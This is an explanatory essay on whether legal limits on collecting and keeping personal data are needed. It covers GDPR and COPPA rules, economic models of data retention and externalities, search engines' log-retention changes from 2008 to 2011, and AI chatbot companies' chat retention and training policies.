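# Whether limits on collecting and keeping personal data need to be written into law

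## The question and the rules that already exist

Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name, phone number, location history or voice recording. Companies collect it when they sell goods and run services, and most can now afford to keep it for as long as they like. Governments have written rules about this since the 1970s. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes how the United States drew up principles called Fair Information Practices in that decade, but applied them seriously only to government and credit reporting. Europe adopted the same principles and applied them to nearly everyone who handles personal data.

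People still disagree about whether limits on collecting and keeping personal data need to be law. Companies can set voluntary limits, but supporters of legal limits expect these to be too rare and too easy to drop. Opponents would rather rely on markets, lawsuits or rules about how companies use data, and some think legal limits cost too much or don't restrict companies in practice. AI has sharpened the disagreement because it gives companies a reason to expect old records to become more useful.

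### The argument in steps

The case for legal limits runs roughly like this:

1. Storage is cheap, so a company can keep data indefinitely at little cost.
2. Later algorithms may extract value from that data which nobody can name today.
3. The company gains the value, while other people bear much of the risk.
4. So companies will not limit themselves.
5. So the law must limit them.

The economist Catherine Tucker illustrates the first three steps in *Privacy, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) with a phone app that photographs a parked car and records its location so that the owner can find it. The photo may outlast the owner because storing it costs so little. In ten years, a health insurer might use parking habits to set premiums. The photo may also show passers-by and other people's license plates, though those people did not choose to create it.

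Price data can settle whether storage is cheap. Tucker adds that deleting digital data properly takes resources, time and care, so companies keep all their data by default. Storage is only one of the costs of holding data, and a breach is another.

The claim about later algorithms is also factual, but it concerns the future and contains two separate claims. The first, that people find unforeseen uses for data, is true. Tucker cites a 2013 study by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel in which liking curly fries on Facebook was among the best predictors of high intelligence, which nobody clicking the button could have guessed. The second is that data stays valuable as it ages, which Tucker doubts. Much of today's data will probably have little predictive power in the future, with genetic data as the big exception, since a person's genes at twenty almost perfectly predict their genes at forty. Experiments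 that train algorithms on older and newer data can test this. But companies act on what they believe about old data, so they may hoard it even if it turns out to be mostly worthless.

Outsiders carry some of the risk, as the bystanders in the photo show. Whether they carry "much" of it depends on how much courts, customers and breaches hurt the company, which economic models try to estimate, and on how much weight one gives to a loss of privacy. Consent does not obviously fix the problem. Tucker cites a 2008 estimate by McDonald and Cranor that reading the privacy policies one encounters would take 244 hours a year. Tucker's earlier work with Avi Goldfarb also found that people grow more reluctant to share data as they get older, whichever generation they belong to, so someone who consents at twenty may well regret it later.

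The fourth step is a prediction about how companies will behave, and the best evidence on it is what they did where no law set a retention period. As worded above, the prediction is too strong, since Tucker points to a growing market for "data-light" and end-to-end encrypted services, whose sellers hold little or no data about their users. The defensible version is that too few companies limit themselves, or that they limit themselves too little, and either claim requires a judgment about how much is enough. Some advocates add that competition won't help. Stucke argues in *AI Antitrust and Privacy* that competition can make privacy worse, and that without stronger guardrails AI may speed up a race to the bottom.

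The last step is a judgment about policy, and it doesn't follow from the fourth alone. It follows only if a law would change what companies do, its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, and no less burdensome remedy would work as well. A person can accept all the earlier steps without accepting the last. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2025) quotes the privacy lawyer Reed Freeman, who wants regulators to go after specific harms, such as improper use of AI in hiring or lending, and to leave the collection of training data alone.

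### Collecting and keeping

A collection limit is a rule on what personal data a company may gather, and a retention limit is a rule on how long the company may keep it. For a voice assistant that waits for a wake word, for example, a collection limit might allow the device to send the company only the few seconds of audio after the wake word. A retention limit might require the company to delete that recording within 30 days after the assistant has carried out the request.

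The company could obey either rule and ignore the other. If it records only the commands but never deletes them, after ten years it will hold thousands of clips of one household. Each clip is dull on its own, but a later algorithm might use them to detect the onset of an illness from changes in someone's voice. If it instead records the kitchen all day and deletes everything at midnight, no archive builds up, but every argument there still passes through the company's servers, and a hacker who gets in at noon can listen too.

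A collection limit also makes the company decide before anyone knows what the data might be worth, so it rules out future uses that nobody has named yet. A retention limit lets the company use the data for a while and then prevents further use. It doesn't undo what the company has already done with the data, so an algorithm trained on the recordings in their first month remains after the recordings are deleted.

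Some evidence suggests that collection itself bothers people. Tucker and Alex Marthews found that people searched differently online after learning that the US National Security Agency had been collecting search queries. The change extended to searches that were merely embarrassing and of no use for catching terrorists. Tucker also notes that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution covers unreasonable seizure as well as unreasonable search, so American law has long treated taking papers as separate from reading them.

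US children's privacy law limits both the collection and the retention of personal data. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) bars commercial websites and online services from collecting personal information from a child under 13 without notifying a parent and obtaining the parent's verifiable consent (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining COPPA*). A separate section of the federal rule that implements the Act allows an operator to keep a child's information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purpose for which it was collected, and then requires the operator to delete it (eCFR, *Data retention and deletion requirements*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, tells companies to check what they do when a parent closes an account or lets a subscription lapse. Final billing may justify keeping the record a little longer, but the company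 must then destroy it securely.

### Article 5 of the GDPR

The most influential general rules are in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became law in 2016 and enforceable in May 2018. Article 5 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out the principles that all handling of personal data must meet. Three of them directly concern collecting and keeping data.

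*Purpose limitation* means that a company may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not reuse it in a way incompatible with those purposes. A shop that takes a customer's address to deliver a parcel would struggle to justify selling the address to an insurer.

*Data minimization* means that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is needed for the purposes of processing it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reads this strictly. Under its *Principles of Data Protection*, a company should not process personal data at all if it could reasonably achieve its purpose by other means.

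*Storage limitation* means that a company may keep data in a form that identifies people for no longer than the purposes require. Because the limit covers only data in that form, a company may keep data forever if it first anonymizes it, that is, changes it so that nobody can identify the people in it.

Article 5 sets no fixed retention period. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, explains in guidance for companies that moderate online content that the right period depends on the purpose. In the ICO's *How long should we keep personal information for?*, a contractor whose AI tool classifies posts may need the data only for as long as the analysis takes, while a contractor that handles users' appeals may need it longer. The same guidance forbids holding personal information indefinitely "just in case" it proves useful. Economists would call the value that stored data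 has because its owner may later find an unforeseen use for it "option value". On the ICO's reading, option value alone does not justify keeping identifiable data.

All of this depends on the purpose. Thomas Helbing's *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, points out that nobody can work out a storage period without a specified purpose. A company that states its purposes broadly therefore has more room under every one of these principles, within whatever limits "specified" and "explicit" impose. But Hoofnagle and colleagues stress that the Article 5 principles still apply after a person has consented, and Article 5 also makes the company responsible for demonstrating that it complies.

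The GDPR's principles have one large exception, for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics. The regulation treats later processing for these purposes as compatible with the original purpose. It also lets a company keep identifiable data longer, provided that the company processes the data solely for these purposes and has safeguards in place. The UK reworded its purpose clause in 2025 but kept the storage exception.

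Helbing reads the storage exception as permission to keep data as a precaution, for research that nobody has yet specified, so the chance that the data will prove useful later is reason enough to keep it. Article 89 of the GDPR then requires researchers to ask, for each study they carry out, whether anonymized data would serve, and to use it if so. A lot of money therefore depends on how far a company's own product development counts as "research" or "statistics", which Article 5 doesn't settle.

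### Where the limits apply at the end of 2026

These principles bind companies in the EU and, through the UK's own version of the GDPR, in Britain. Bloomberg Government lists similar laws in Canada, Australia, Brazil and India. The EU may soon loosen the GDPR. In October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position for a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the package would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data but make AI training easier. It is not yet law, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own position only in February 2027. The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law, according to Mayer Brown's *State privacy law tracker*. It does have COPPA, which covers children under 13. A revised COPPA rule took effect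 on April 22, 2026, and according to EMARKETER's *As COPPA tightens children's data rules, marketers turn to context* (2026), it now counts biometrics as personal information. Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, counts nineteen states that passed comprehensive privacy laws between June 2018 and June 2024. Four more in 2026 brought the total to 23, according to Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*. A Republican-backed bill, the SECURE Data Act, would replace the state laws with one national standard. IANS (2026), in *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection*, reported that critics at a June hearing thought the bill weaker than the better state laws.

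### Three questions that the debate merges

Do companies voluntarily limit the personal data they collect and keep? Does a law change what they do? Do the benefits of that change outweigh the drawbacks? Each question needs its own evidence, though people often argue as though one answer covered all three.

Finding out whether companies voluntarily limit the personal data they collect and keep requires looking at cases where the law doesn't already make them do so. A European company that deletes its logs after 18 months may be doing so voluntarily or to comply with the GDPR, and the deletion alone doesn't show which. A company that shortens its retention period under pressure from a regulator is even harder to classify.

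Legal limits on personal data don't always change what companies do, and for two decades Europe's limits had little effect in practice. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 contained many of the same requirements as the GDPR, which replaced it, but Hoofnagle and colleagues report that few companies complied because the fines were tiny. As late as 2017, the French regulator fined Facebook €150,000, the maximum then available, for tracking users for advertising. The GDPR raised fines to eight figures, which gives companies a much better reason to comply. But Hoofnagle and colleagues also predicted that some businesses would respond by using more data, because they would discover how useful it was while taking stock of it for legal compliance.

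Many American state privacy laws set few limits on collecting or keeping personal data. Solove (2026) writes in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* that nearly all of them take a notice-and-choice approach, in which a company largely decides for itself what to collect, tells people about it, and lets them opt out of certain uses. Maryland is the main exception, with a strict data minimization rule. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, calls almost all the state laws copies of a bill that industry originally wrote (*States get failing grades for privacy laws but tide may be turning*, EPIC). If companies hold as much data after a notice-and-choice law as before, that is weak evidence against legal limits, because the law barely set any.

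Whether limits cost too much depends on values as well as measurements. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that produced the count of 23 states, complains that differing state rules raise compliance costs and make it harder to innovate. Researchers can measure some of these effects, along with lost investment or advertising revenue. It is much harder to put a monetary value on the harm avoided by deleting data. Not everyone accepts that comparing costs and benefits can settle the question. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists the protection of personal data as a right, and people who start from the Charter will accept a lot of lost revenue before they call a limit too expensive.

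## Economic models of why a company keeps data it has no use for yet

Suppose a company holds a record that it no longer needs. It can delete the record now, or keep it for another year and face the same choice again. A company that cares only about profit will keep the record if

*V* > *S* + *L*

*V* is the expected value of any future use that the extra year makes possible. *S* is the cost of storing the record for that year, and *L* is the company's own expected loss from a breach, a fine or departing customers. An expected value is an amount multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $4 million counts as a $40,000 loss.

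Other people can lose too. If a thief steals the record and takes out a loan in someone's name, the victim may spend weeks clearing it up, and the company may never pay for those weeks. Economists call a cost like this an externality, because it falls on someone outside the decision. Adding it gives the test for whether society as a whole gains from another year of storage:

*V* > *S* + *L* + *H*

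*H* is the expected harm to people that the company doesn't pay for. Harm that it does compensate is already counted in *L*. Society's test should leave out fines, because a fine moves money to the government without destroying anything. The example below has no fines.

### A worked example

A supermarket chain has the purchase histories of a million people who stopped using its loyalty card, and it has no plans to use those histories. The numbers in this example are invented, and each covers one year.

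| | Company's sum | Society's sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of finding a use worth $5 million | +$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| Storage | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| 1% chance of a breach that costs the chain $4 million | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |
| 1% chance that the breach does $20 of unpaid harm to each of a million people | not counted | −$200,000 |
| Total | +$50,000 | −$150,000 |

The chain keeps the histories, though society would be better off if it deleted them. This can happen even if nobody at the chain is careless or malicious. The unpaid harm can also be small, since anything above $5 a person makes society's total negative.

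The cost of storage hardly affects the decision, since free storage would raise the chain's total from $50,000 to $60,000 and leave its choice the same. Cheap storage makes it possible to keep everything, but the difference between the best choice for the company and the best choice for society comes entirely from *H*.

Suppose a breach would cost the chain $10 million instead of $4 million, perhaps because more shoppers would leave. The expected loss rises to $100,000, the chain's total falls to −$10,000, and it deletes the histories even though no law requires it to. The chain would do the same at any breach cost above $9 million, which is why some people would rather raise companies' liability than regulate storage.

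So the case for a legal limit requires that *H* be large and that something keep it out of *L*. One reason it stays out is that victims often can't tell whose breach hurt them. Cory Doctorow's *Data is the new toxic waste* (Craphound, 2020) argues that breaches are cumulative, because thieves store everything that leaks and combine it with later leaks. Merging datasets can also identify people in a supposedly anonymous one. If a fraud used data leaked from four companies, it's hard to make any one of them pay for it.

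### Why uncertainty makes old data worth keeping

The 2% is the least certain number in the table, because nobody can estimate with much confidence the probability of a use they can't yet name. For a company that can choose which projects to pursue, this uncertainty is often a reason to keep the data.

Suppose analyzing the old purchase histories would cost $5 million, and a cheap pilot study would first show what the results were worth. If the results are certain to be worth $5 million, the project makes no profit and the data is worth nothing. If they are equally likely to be worth nothing or $10 million, the average is still $5 million, but the chain can drop the project in the bad case and make $5 million in the good one, so the data is worth $2.5 million. With a 75% chance of nothing and a 25% chance of $20 million, the average is again $5 million, but the data is worth $3.75 million.

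Data has option value because a company can use it if it proves valuable and discard it if it doesn't. Deleting the data permanently removes that option, while keeping the data costs little. The same reasoning applies again next year, so a company that repeatedly decides to wait one more year can end up keeping the data forever.

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, an academic, and Kenneth Cukier, a journalist at *The Economist*, popularized the idea in their book *Big Data* (2013). Their version, as Health Data Management's *The Big Data Revolution* summarizes it, counts every possible future use of the data, not only the unforeseen ones. An excerpt from the book, Markets Media's *Big Data*, compares the problem of pricing this value to that of pricing financial derivatives before the Black-Scholes equation of the 1970s. When Facebook went public in 2012, its accounts showed $6.3 billion in assets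 and put the value of its stored information at roughly zero, while its banks valued the company at $104 billion. Some of that gap reflects brand and talent, so it doesn't measure what the data was worth, but it does show that accounting gives managers little guidance on what to delete.

The excerpt also has an anecdote in which *V* and *L* conflict. A senior executive at a large American wireless carrier told Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier that the carrier had considered listing its data as a corporate asset. Its lawyers stopped the project because they feared that doing so could make the carrier legally liable for the data, but in the anecdote they did not object to storing it.

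Unlike supporters of legal limits, the Center for Data Innovation concludes in its review of the book that policymakers should encourage responsible reuse of data. It argues that much of the value of data comes from reuse that nobody foresaw, so data minimization would amount to a "use once" policy. The conclusion follows if the unforeseen uses mostly benefit people, but option value alone doesn't show that they do. For example, a life insurer might buy the purchase histories to spot heavy drinkers. That is also an unforeseen use, and the shoppers' losses from it belong in *H*.

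For the option to have value, there must also be some chance that the histories will be worth more than the analysis costs. If they could never be worth more than $4 million and the analysis costs $5 million, the option is worthless, however uncertain their exact value is. Data that loses predictive power as it ages gets closer to this case, so the measured value of old data matters a great deal to the argument.

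### When a rival keeps its data

The models so far describe a company deciding alone, but rivals can push it to keep data that it would rather delete. In the table below, two companies sell similar services, and each either deletes customer data after a year or keeps it. The figures are invented and show annual profits in millions of dollars.

| | B deletes | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A deletes** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 12 |
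| **A keeps** | A earns 12, B earns 5 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

A company that keeps its data while its rival deletes its own can target its offers better and win customers. If both keep their data, the advantage cancels out, and each still has to pay for storage and risk a breach. For example, two companies might each earn 10 if both delete their data and 8 if both keep it. If only one keeps its data, it earns 12 and the other earns 5. Each company earns more by keeping its data whatever the other does, so both keep it and earn 8 instead of 10.

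Each company would therefore welcome a rule that bound them both, but neither would keep a promise to delete data without one. Yahoo, for example, cut the time it kept search logs and later lengthened it again. Rivals who deal with each other for years can sometimes keep an agreement without a law, but only if each can tell when the other cheats, and outsiders can't easily see whether a company has deleted its data.

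The table supports a legal limit only when it's combined with *H*. Price competition has the same structure, since two shops would both earn more if neither ever cut its prices, but customers gain what the shops lose, and few people want a law against discounts. Similarly, if keeping data gave customers a much better service, the rivalry that lowers both companies' profits would be good for everyone else.

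The payoffs also depend on old data helping a company win customers. If enough customers prefer a company that holds little data about them, as buyers of Tucker's "data-light" services do, companies gain customers by deleting data and are under pressure to delete it.

### How one person's data reveals another's

The formal models explain in more detail where *H* comes from. They cover which data companies collect and who gets to use it, but none includes a decision to delete data, so they are more directly relevant to collection limits than to retention limits.

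*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys users' data to guess each user's "type", such as a set of tastes. The model measures lost privacy as the amount by which data reduces the platform's error in guessing a person's type. The platform makes each user a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the payment can include a free service. Because users' types are correlated, one user's data also improves the platform's guesses about other users.

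This lowers the price of everyone's data. Take two users, Ann and Ben, whose types are perfectly correlated. Suppose that complete knowledge of either person is worth $60 to the platform, and that each of them would pay $180 to prevent it. Nobody should sell, since privacy is worth three times as much to the users as the information is to the platform. The formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues give the following result:

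- If only Ann sells, the platform's error about each of them falls by half. Ann would want $90 for that, and the platform would gain only $60 from knowing more about both, so it won't buy from Ann alone.
- If Ben is already selling, the platform has half of what there is to know about Ann anyway. Ann's own data raises this from one half to two thirds. The extra loss is a sixth of $180, so Ann will sell for $30, and the same goes for Ben.
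- The platform therefore pays $60 in total for information worth $80 and makes $20. Ann and Ben each lose $120 worth of privacy and receive $30.

The platform gains $20 and the two users together lose $180, even though each user acted sensibly given what the other did. Low prices for data are therefore poor evidence that people don't care about privacy, a claim often used to argue against privacy regulation.

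The result depends on which stable outcome occurs. If Ann and Ben both refused, neither would have any reason to accept $30, so refusal is also stable. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets whichever stable outcome it prefers, which seems reasonable for a platform with millions of users who can't coordinate, but less so for a small group. The damage also requires that some people value their privacy more than the platform values their information, and that they are similar enough to others for other people's data to reveal something about them. If either condition fails, the market reaches the right outcome.

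When people who care little about privacy resemble people who care a lot, data about the first group reveals information about the second. In the model, closing the data market altogether raises welfare if the harm to the second group exceeds the total gain from information about the first. In an example with two groups of ten people, fairly weak correlations between the groups are enough for closure to raise welfare.

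Competition between two platforms can leave welfare higher or lower than a monopoly would, depending on conditions. Welfare can be lower when a rival attracts some users by exposing less about them, because this can split users between the platforms when they would all be better off on one.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a tax set separately for each person would fix the problem, but the government would need to know how much each person values privacy. A uniform tax might block useful trades along with harmful ones. Rather than a legal ban on data markets, they propose that a trusted intermediary collect everyone's data and remove whatever it reveals about people who chose not to share. In the model, this is always at least as good as closing the market, but it requires an intermediary that everyone can trust with all the data, and they leave that problem open.

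### Why consent may not be enough

In *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019) reach a similar conclusion for a company that sells an online service and asks users for consent. They deliberately assume that users read and understand everything, so the result does not depend on the length of privacy policies.

The company in the model collects some data that reveals things only about the user and some that also reveals things about people who never signed up. The paper gives several examples of the second kind. MIT students showed that they could predict a man's sexual orientation from his Facebook friends. Genetic researchers found that if 2% of a population takes a DNA test, investigators can identify nearly everyone else. When careful drivers let an insurer track their driving in exchange for a discount, the insurer infers that the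 remaining drivers are less careful and charges them more.

The company profits from exposing people who don't use its service because that makes staying out less attractive. Suppose the service is worth $10 to someone who would lose $4 worth of privacy by joining. If they would lose no privacy by staying out, the company can charge at most $6. If other users' data already exposes them, so that they would lose $3 worth of privacy by staying out, they will pay up to $9, and the company earns $3 more per user.

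As a result, the company collects too much data that reveals things about other people and, if anything, too little of the rest. The total is still too high even if everyone joins and no outsiders are left to harm, because the threat of being exposed anyway is enough to get people to accept. In a version of the model with many small websites, none has enough data to make collecting it worthwhile, but they start collecting once data brokers buy and combine the data.

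Choi and colleagues then test some legal remedies. A rule that requires users to opt in before a company collects sensitive data can fail completely if the company may offer a discount for opting in. Each person accepts a small discount because other people's consent has already exposed most of what the company could learn about that person. Forbidding such discounts helps. Choi and colleagues conclude that a ban on collection may be necessary for data that reveals a lot about other people and does little to improve the service. This is the closest any of these models comes to the argument for a legal limit on collection, and it covers only some kinds of data.

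The conclusion that companies collect too much data also depends on one person's data harming other people more than it helps them. Choi and colleagues show that companies no longer collect too much when the data mostly benefits others, as when traffic data from some drivers shortens everyone's trip.

### Data that too few companies use

*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) starts from the idea that data is nonrival, meaning that any number of companies can use the same data at once. A barrel of oil, by contrast, is gone once someone burns it. An algorithm that learns to spot skin cancer from every hospital's images should beat one trained on a single hospital's, and sharing the images doesn't use them up.

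In their model, every purchase creates data, data improves companies' products, and people dislike having companies use data about them. A company that sells its data to others earns money from the sale but raises the chance that a rival will replace it. Jones and Tonetti compare what happens under different owners with the choice of an ideal planner who weighs everyone's interests. The 2019 version of the paper gives these results for its main numerical example:

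| Who controls the data | Share the company itself uses | Share other companies use | Welfare (ideal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 56% | 56% | 1 |
| Consumers | 49% | 49% | 0.995 |
| Companies | 100% | 13% | 0.925 |
| Companies, with data sales banned | 100% | 0% | 0.396 |

Companies use too much of their own data because they ignore their customers' wish for privacy, and they share too little of it with everyone else. Jones and Tonetti revised the figures in slides from March 2020, where the last three welfare numbers are 0.99, 0.89 and 0.34, but the ranking stayed the same.

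Opponents of privacy law could easily misuse the bottom row. The ban in the model stops companies from selling data to one another but lets each keep using all of its own, whereas a retention limit restricts how long a company can keep its own data. The model can't show what old data is worth, because Jones and Tonetti assume that data loses all its value at the end of each period. They also describe the numbers as illustrations of how the model works. Most of the large loss comes from assuming that every company can learn from every other company's data, but a hospital that can't clean up its own scans won't gain much from a thousand other hospitals' scans. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that the conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry.

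Still, the paper identifies something that the keep-or-delete test left out. Stored data can benefit people who don't pay the company for it, and society's test should count this benefit, *B*:

*V* + *B* > *S* + *L* + *H*

If the supermarket's purchase histories gave researchers who study diet and cancer an expected $200,000 worth of benefit a year, society's total would rise from −$150,000 to +$50,000, and deleting them would be a mistake. The GDPR's research exception makes sense on this view, as does concern about companies deleting data that others could have used. But a company that keeps data without sharing it produces no *B*, so *B* can't justify keeping the data.

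### Stored data as a liability

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thinks companies misjudge their own costs and benefits of keeping data because *L* in the formula is much larger than managers believe. His *Data Is a Toxic Asset, So Why Not Throw It Out?* (2016) argues that saving everything once seemed sensible because the data might someday make money, but that the breaches of 2015 showed how much it could cost. Hackers broke into the British telecommunications company TalkTalk three times in 12 months, and the company lost over 100,000 customers and about £60 million.

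The case for a law would be weaker if companies kept unused data only because they misjudged its value or risk. A supermarket chain that thinks a breach would cost $4 million, when it would cost $10 million, needs better information, and insurers or bad publicity might provide it. Schneier gives three reasons why companies keep such data. They believe the hype about big data, they underestimate the risk of a breach, or, like many start-ups, they understand both the hype and the risk and gamble anyway. The first two are mistakes that experience can correct.

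The gamble is rational for a company that would get the full benefit of a lucky discovery but bear only part of the cost of a disaster. A start-up with $1 million can't lose more than that, however bad the breach. If it held the supermarket's data, its expected loss would be $10,000 instead of $40,000, and the rest would fall on its creditors and the people in the records. This is presumably why Schneier, who argues that deletion is often in a company's own interest, still wants the law to regulate collection, storage, use, resale and disposal, and to make executives personally liable.

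Deletion also has a financial cost, which people who argue for it on security grounds can understate. Schneier suggests that Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, could have deleted each customer's identifying details after processing their payment, which would have made the 2015 breach far less damaging. But he concedes that the site couldn't then have charged a recurring monthly fee, so it would have earned less.

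As data ages, its value may fall faster than the harm a breach would cause. Some of the records that hackers stole from the US Office of Personnel Management in 2015 were decades old. A thirty-year-old background check can still embarrass someone, though a marketing department has little use for an address that old. If *V* shrinks with time and *H* doesn't, the case for deletion gets stronger every year, even for data that was worth keeping at first.

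### Predictions that evidence could check

The keep-or-delete formula predicts that companies will shorten retention when their own losses rise, for example after a breach or when a credible fine becomes possible. They should respond much less to harm that costs them nothing. If companies routinely deleted data that was dangerous to others but cheap for them to hold, *H* would be a weak argument for a law. Option value predicts that companies will keep data even after tests show it has no current use, and will keep it longer when a new kind of algorithm raises their hopes. Schneier's account predicts that retention became shorter after 2015 if companies learned from that year's breaches, and that start-ups were slower to change.

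According to the competition table, a company that shortens its retention period alone will lose business or reverse the decision, and a limit on the whole industry will cost each company less. A company that cut its retention period alone and lost nothing would be evidence against this prediction.

Acemoglu and colleagues' model implies that people will accept less money for their data as similar people share theirs. An experimenter could test this by offering people money for their data after telling some of them that their friends had already sold. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey that is loosely consistent with the model, in which most MIT students agreed to give away three close friends' email addresses for a free pizza. People who ignore the harm they do to others would be expected to agree, but so would people who think an email address is harmless.

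Choi and colleagues' model predicts that opt-in rules will barely reduce data collection where companies can pay people to agree, and will reduce it more where they can't. Laws differ on whether companies may pay for consent, so researchers can test this prediction by comparing places with different laws. Jones and Tonetti's model predicts that companies will use nearly all the data they hold but sell little of it to rivals, and that companies less worried about being replaced will sell more.

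## What companies chose when no law fixed the period

Between 2008 and 2011, the three biggest American search engines all changed how long they kept search records. No law set the period, so their choices are a rare chance to see whether companies limit themselves. A search log usually holds the words someone typed, the time, the IP address of their internet connection, and the number in a cookie, a small file that lets a website recognize a returning browser. A year of these entries can reveal a person's illnesses, debts and job hunts.

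### Search logs from 2008 to 2011

The table below draws on three news reports: the Los Angeles Times' *Yahoo rolls out new data-retention policy* (December 2008), Out-Law News' *Yahoo! expands search engine data retention period* (April 2011), and the Los Angeles Times' *Yahoo to keep records of users' search engine queries* (April 2011).

| Date | Company | Change in retention period | What the company did at the end of the period |
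|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | Google | 18 months to 9 | Altered the logs to make searchers harder to identify, without publishing exactly how |
| December 2008 | Yahoo | 13 months to 90 days | Removed part of each IP address, changed the cookies and deleted other identifying details, except in fraud and security cases |
| January 2010 | Microsoft (Bing) | 18 months to 6 | Removed identifying information, including IP addresses |
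| April 2011 | Yahoo | 90 days to 18 months | Kept the raw search logs until then |

These companies all removed identifiers from their search logs but kept the rest, including the words people had typed. Someone who searched for their own name, then their street, then a divorce lawyer might still be easy to recognize. A partial IP address is also a clue. If a company drops the last of the address's four numbers, only 256 addresses match the rest.

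Google and Microsoft each treated IP addresses and cookies on different schedules, so the period for either company depends on the identifier. That is probably why the Los Angeles Times gave nine months for Google in 2008 but at least 18 months in 2011, and still gave 18 months for Microsoft after the Bing cut. Kevin Bankston of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in 2008 that nobody could judge Yahoo's change without knowing its exact method, and that with a weak method it would be "more privacy PR than privacy protection."

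The companies also made these cuts partly under government pressure. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's national data protection authorities, had asked search engines to erase user data after six months, and the US Congress was investigating how technology companies tracked people. Microsoft cut Bing's retention period after pressure from the European Commission. But Yahoo's 90 days was half the period the European authorities had requested, so pressure alone doesn't explain it. Anne Toth, Yahoo's head of privacy, called the change a step forward in self-regulation that would set Yahoo apart from its rivals and build trust.

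Microsoft's response in 2008 fits the competition table, in which each company would accept a limit if its rivals were bound too. Microsoft kept data for 18 months and said it would support an industry standard of six months, but no such standard emerged.

Yahoo's voluntary 90-day limit can have been fully in force for only about a year, because the company had not planned to apply it across all its services until mid-2010 and set July 2011 as the start of the 18-month period. Toth announced both the cut and the reversal. Yahoo explained that it was moving "closer to the competitive norm across the industry" and would offer people a more individualized experience. It made the change even though the European authorities had asked for a limit of six months.

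Between the two announcements, Yahoo's share of US searches fell from 20% to 16%, while Google held about 66%. These figures can't show whether the short retention period drove customers away, because Microsoft launched Bing in 2009 and by late 2010 was also supplying Yahoo's US search results. Economists later found little sign that shorter retention had made search results worse. Yahoo used the records to personalize content and target advertising, according to the Associated Press' *Yahoo plans to keep search records for 18 months*, and these uses may have mattered more to it than search quality. The falling share does suggest that a promise to strip identifiers sooner didn't attract many searchers.

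The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, drew a stronger conclusion in *Yahoo! Data Retention*. It called the reversal part of a race to the bottom and argued that self-regulation won't be enough if companies truly believe that limits put them at a disadvantage. The argument doesn't depend on that belief being correct, since Yahoo dropped its limit because of it, or at least gave it as its reason. Still, Yahoo was one struggling company, and a stronger one might have kept its promise.

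### How researchers studied chatbot policies

Companies that run AI chatbots now face a similar choice about records that reveal more. A search for "HIV test" suggests a worry, while a conversation about the result may include how the person caught the virus, who else knows and what the person fears.

The most careful comparison of these companies is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It covers the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates had nearly 90% of the US market. The Stanford team started from each company's main privacy policy, followed its links, and opened new accounts to find the documents a user would be shown. They collected 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They sorted the contents by hand into categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second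 member checked each person's work.

They concluded that all six companies appear to train their models on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention AI training. For Amazon, they relied on a notice inside the chatbot that the company may review and retain interactions to improve its AI models. Four of the six also appear to train on chats from children. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and other identifiers from chats before training, and that doesn't remove other personal details revealed in the conversation.

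King and colleagues list three companies, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, in their comparison table as keeping chats indefinitely, but they also report that all six companies they compared appear to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. OpenAI is in the table because it keeps a chat until the user deletes it, as email accounts do with messages. Many people want to return to old conversations and would be annoyed if a company erased them after a month. The harder question is what the company does with the chats while it keeps them.

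### Retention and training at the end of 2026

The periods below for Anthropic (*How long do you store my data?*), OpenAI (*Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*) and Google (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*) come from the companies' 2026 help pages. Those for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon come from King and colleagues and may have changed since May 2025.

| Company and chatbot | How long it keeps ordinary consumer chats | Trains on them by default? | Clear way to refuse training? |
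|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; de-identified copies for up to 5 years if the user allows training | Yes, according to King and colleagues; Anthropic describes it as opt-in | Yes |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or indefinitely if the user chooses; up to 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat | Yes, for adults | Yes |
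| Meta (Meta AI) | As long as Meta needs them, with no stated maximum | Yes | No |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | For a limited time | Yes | Yes |
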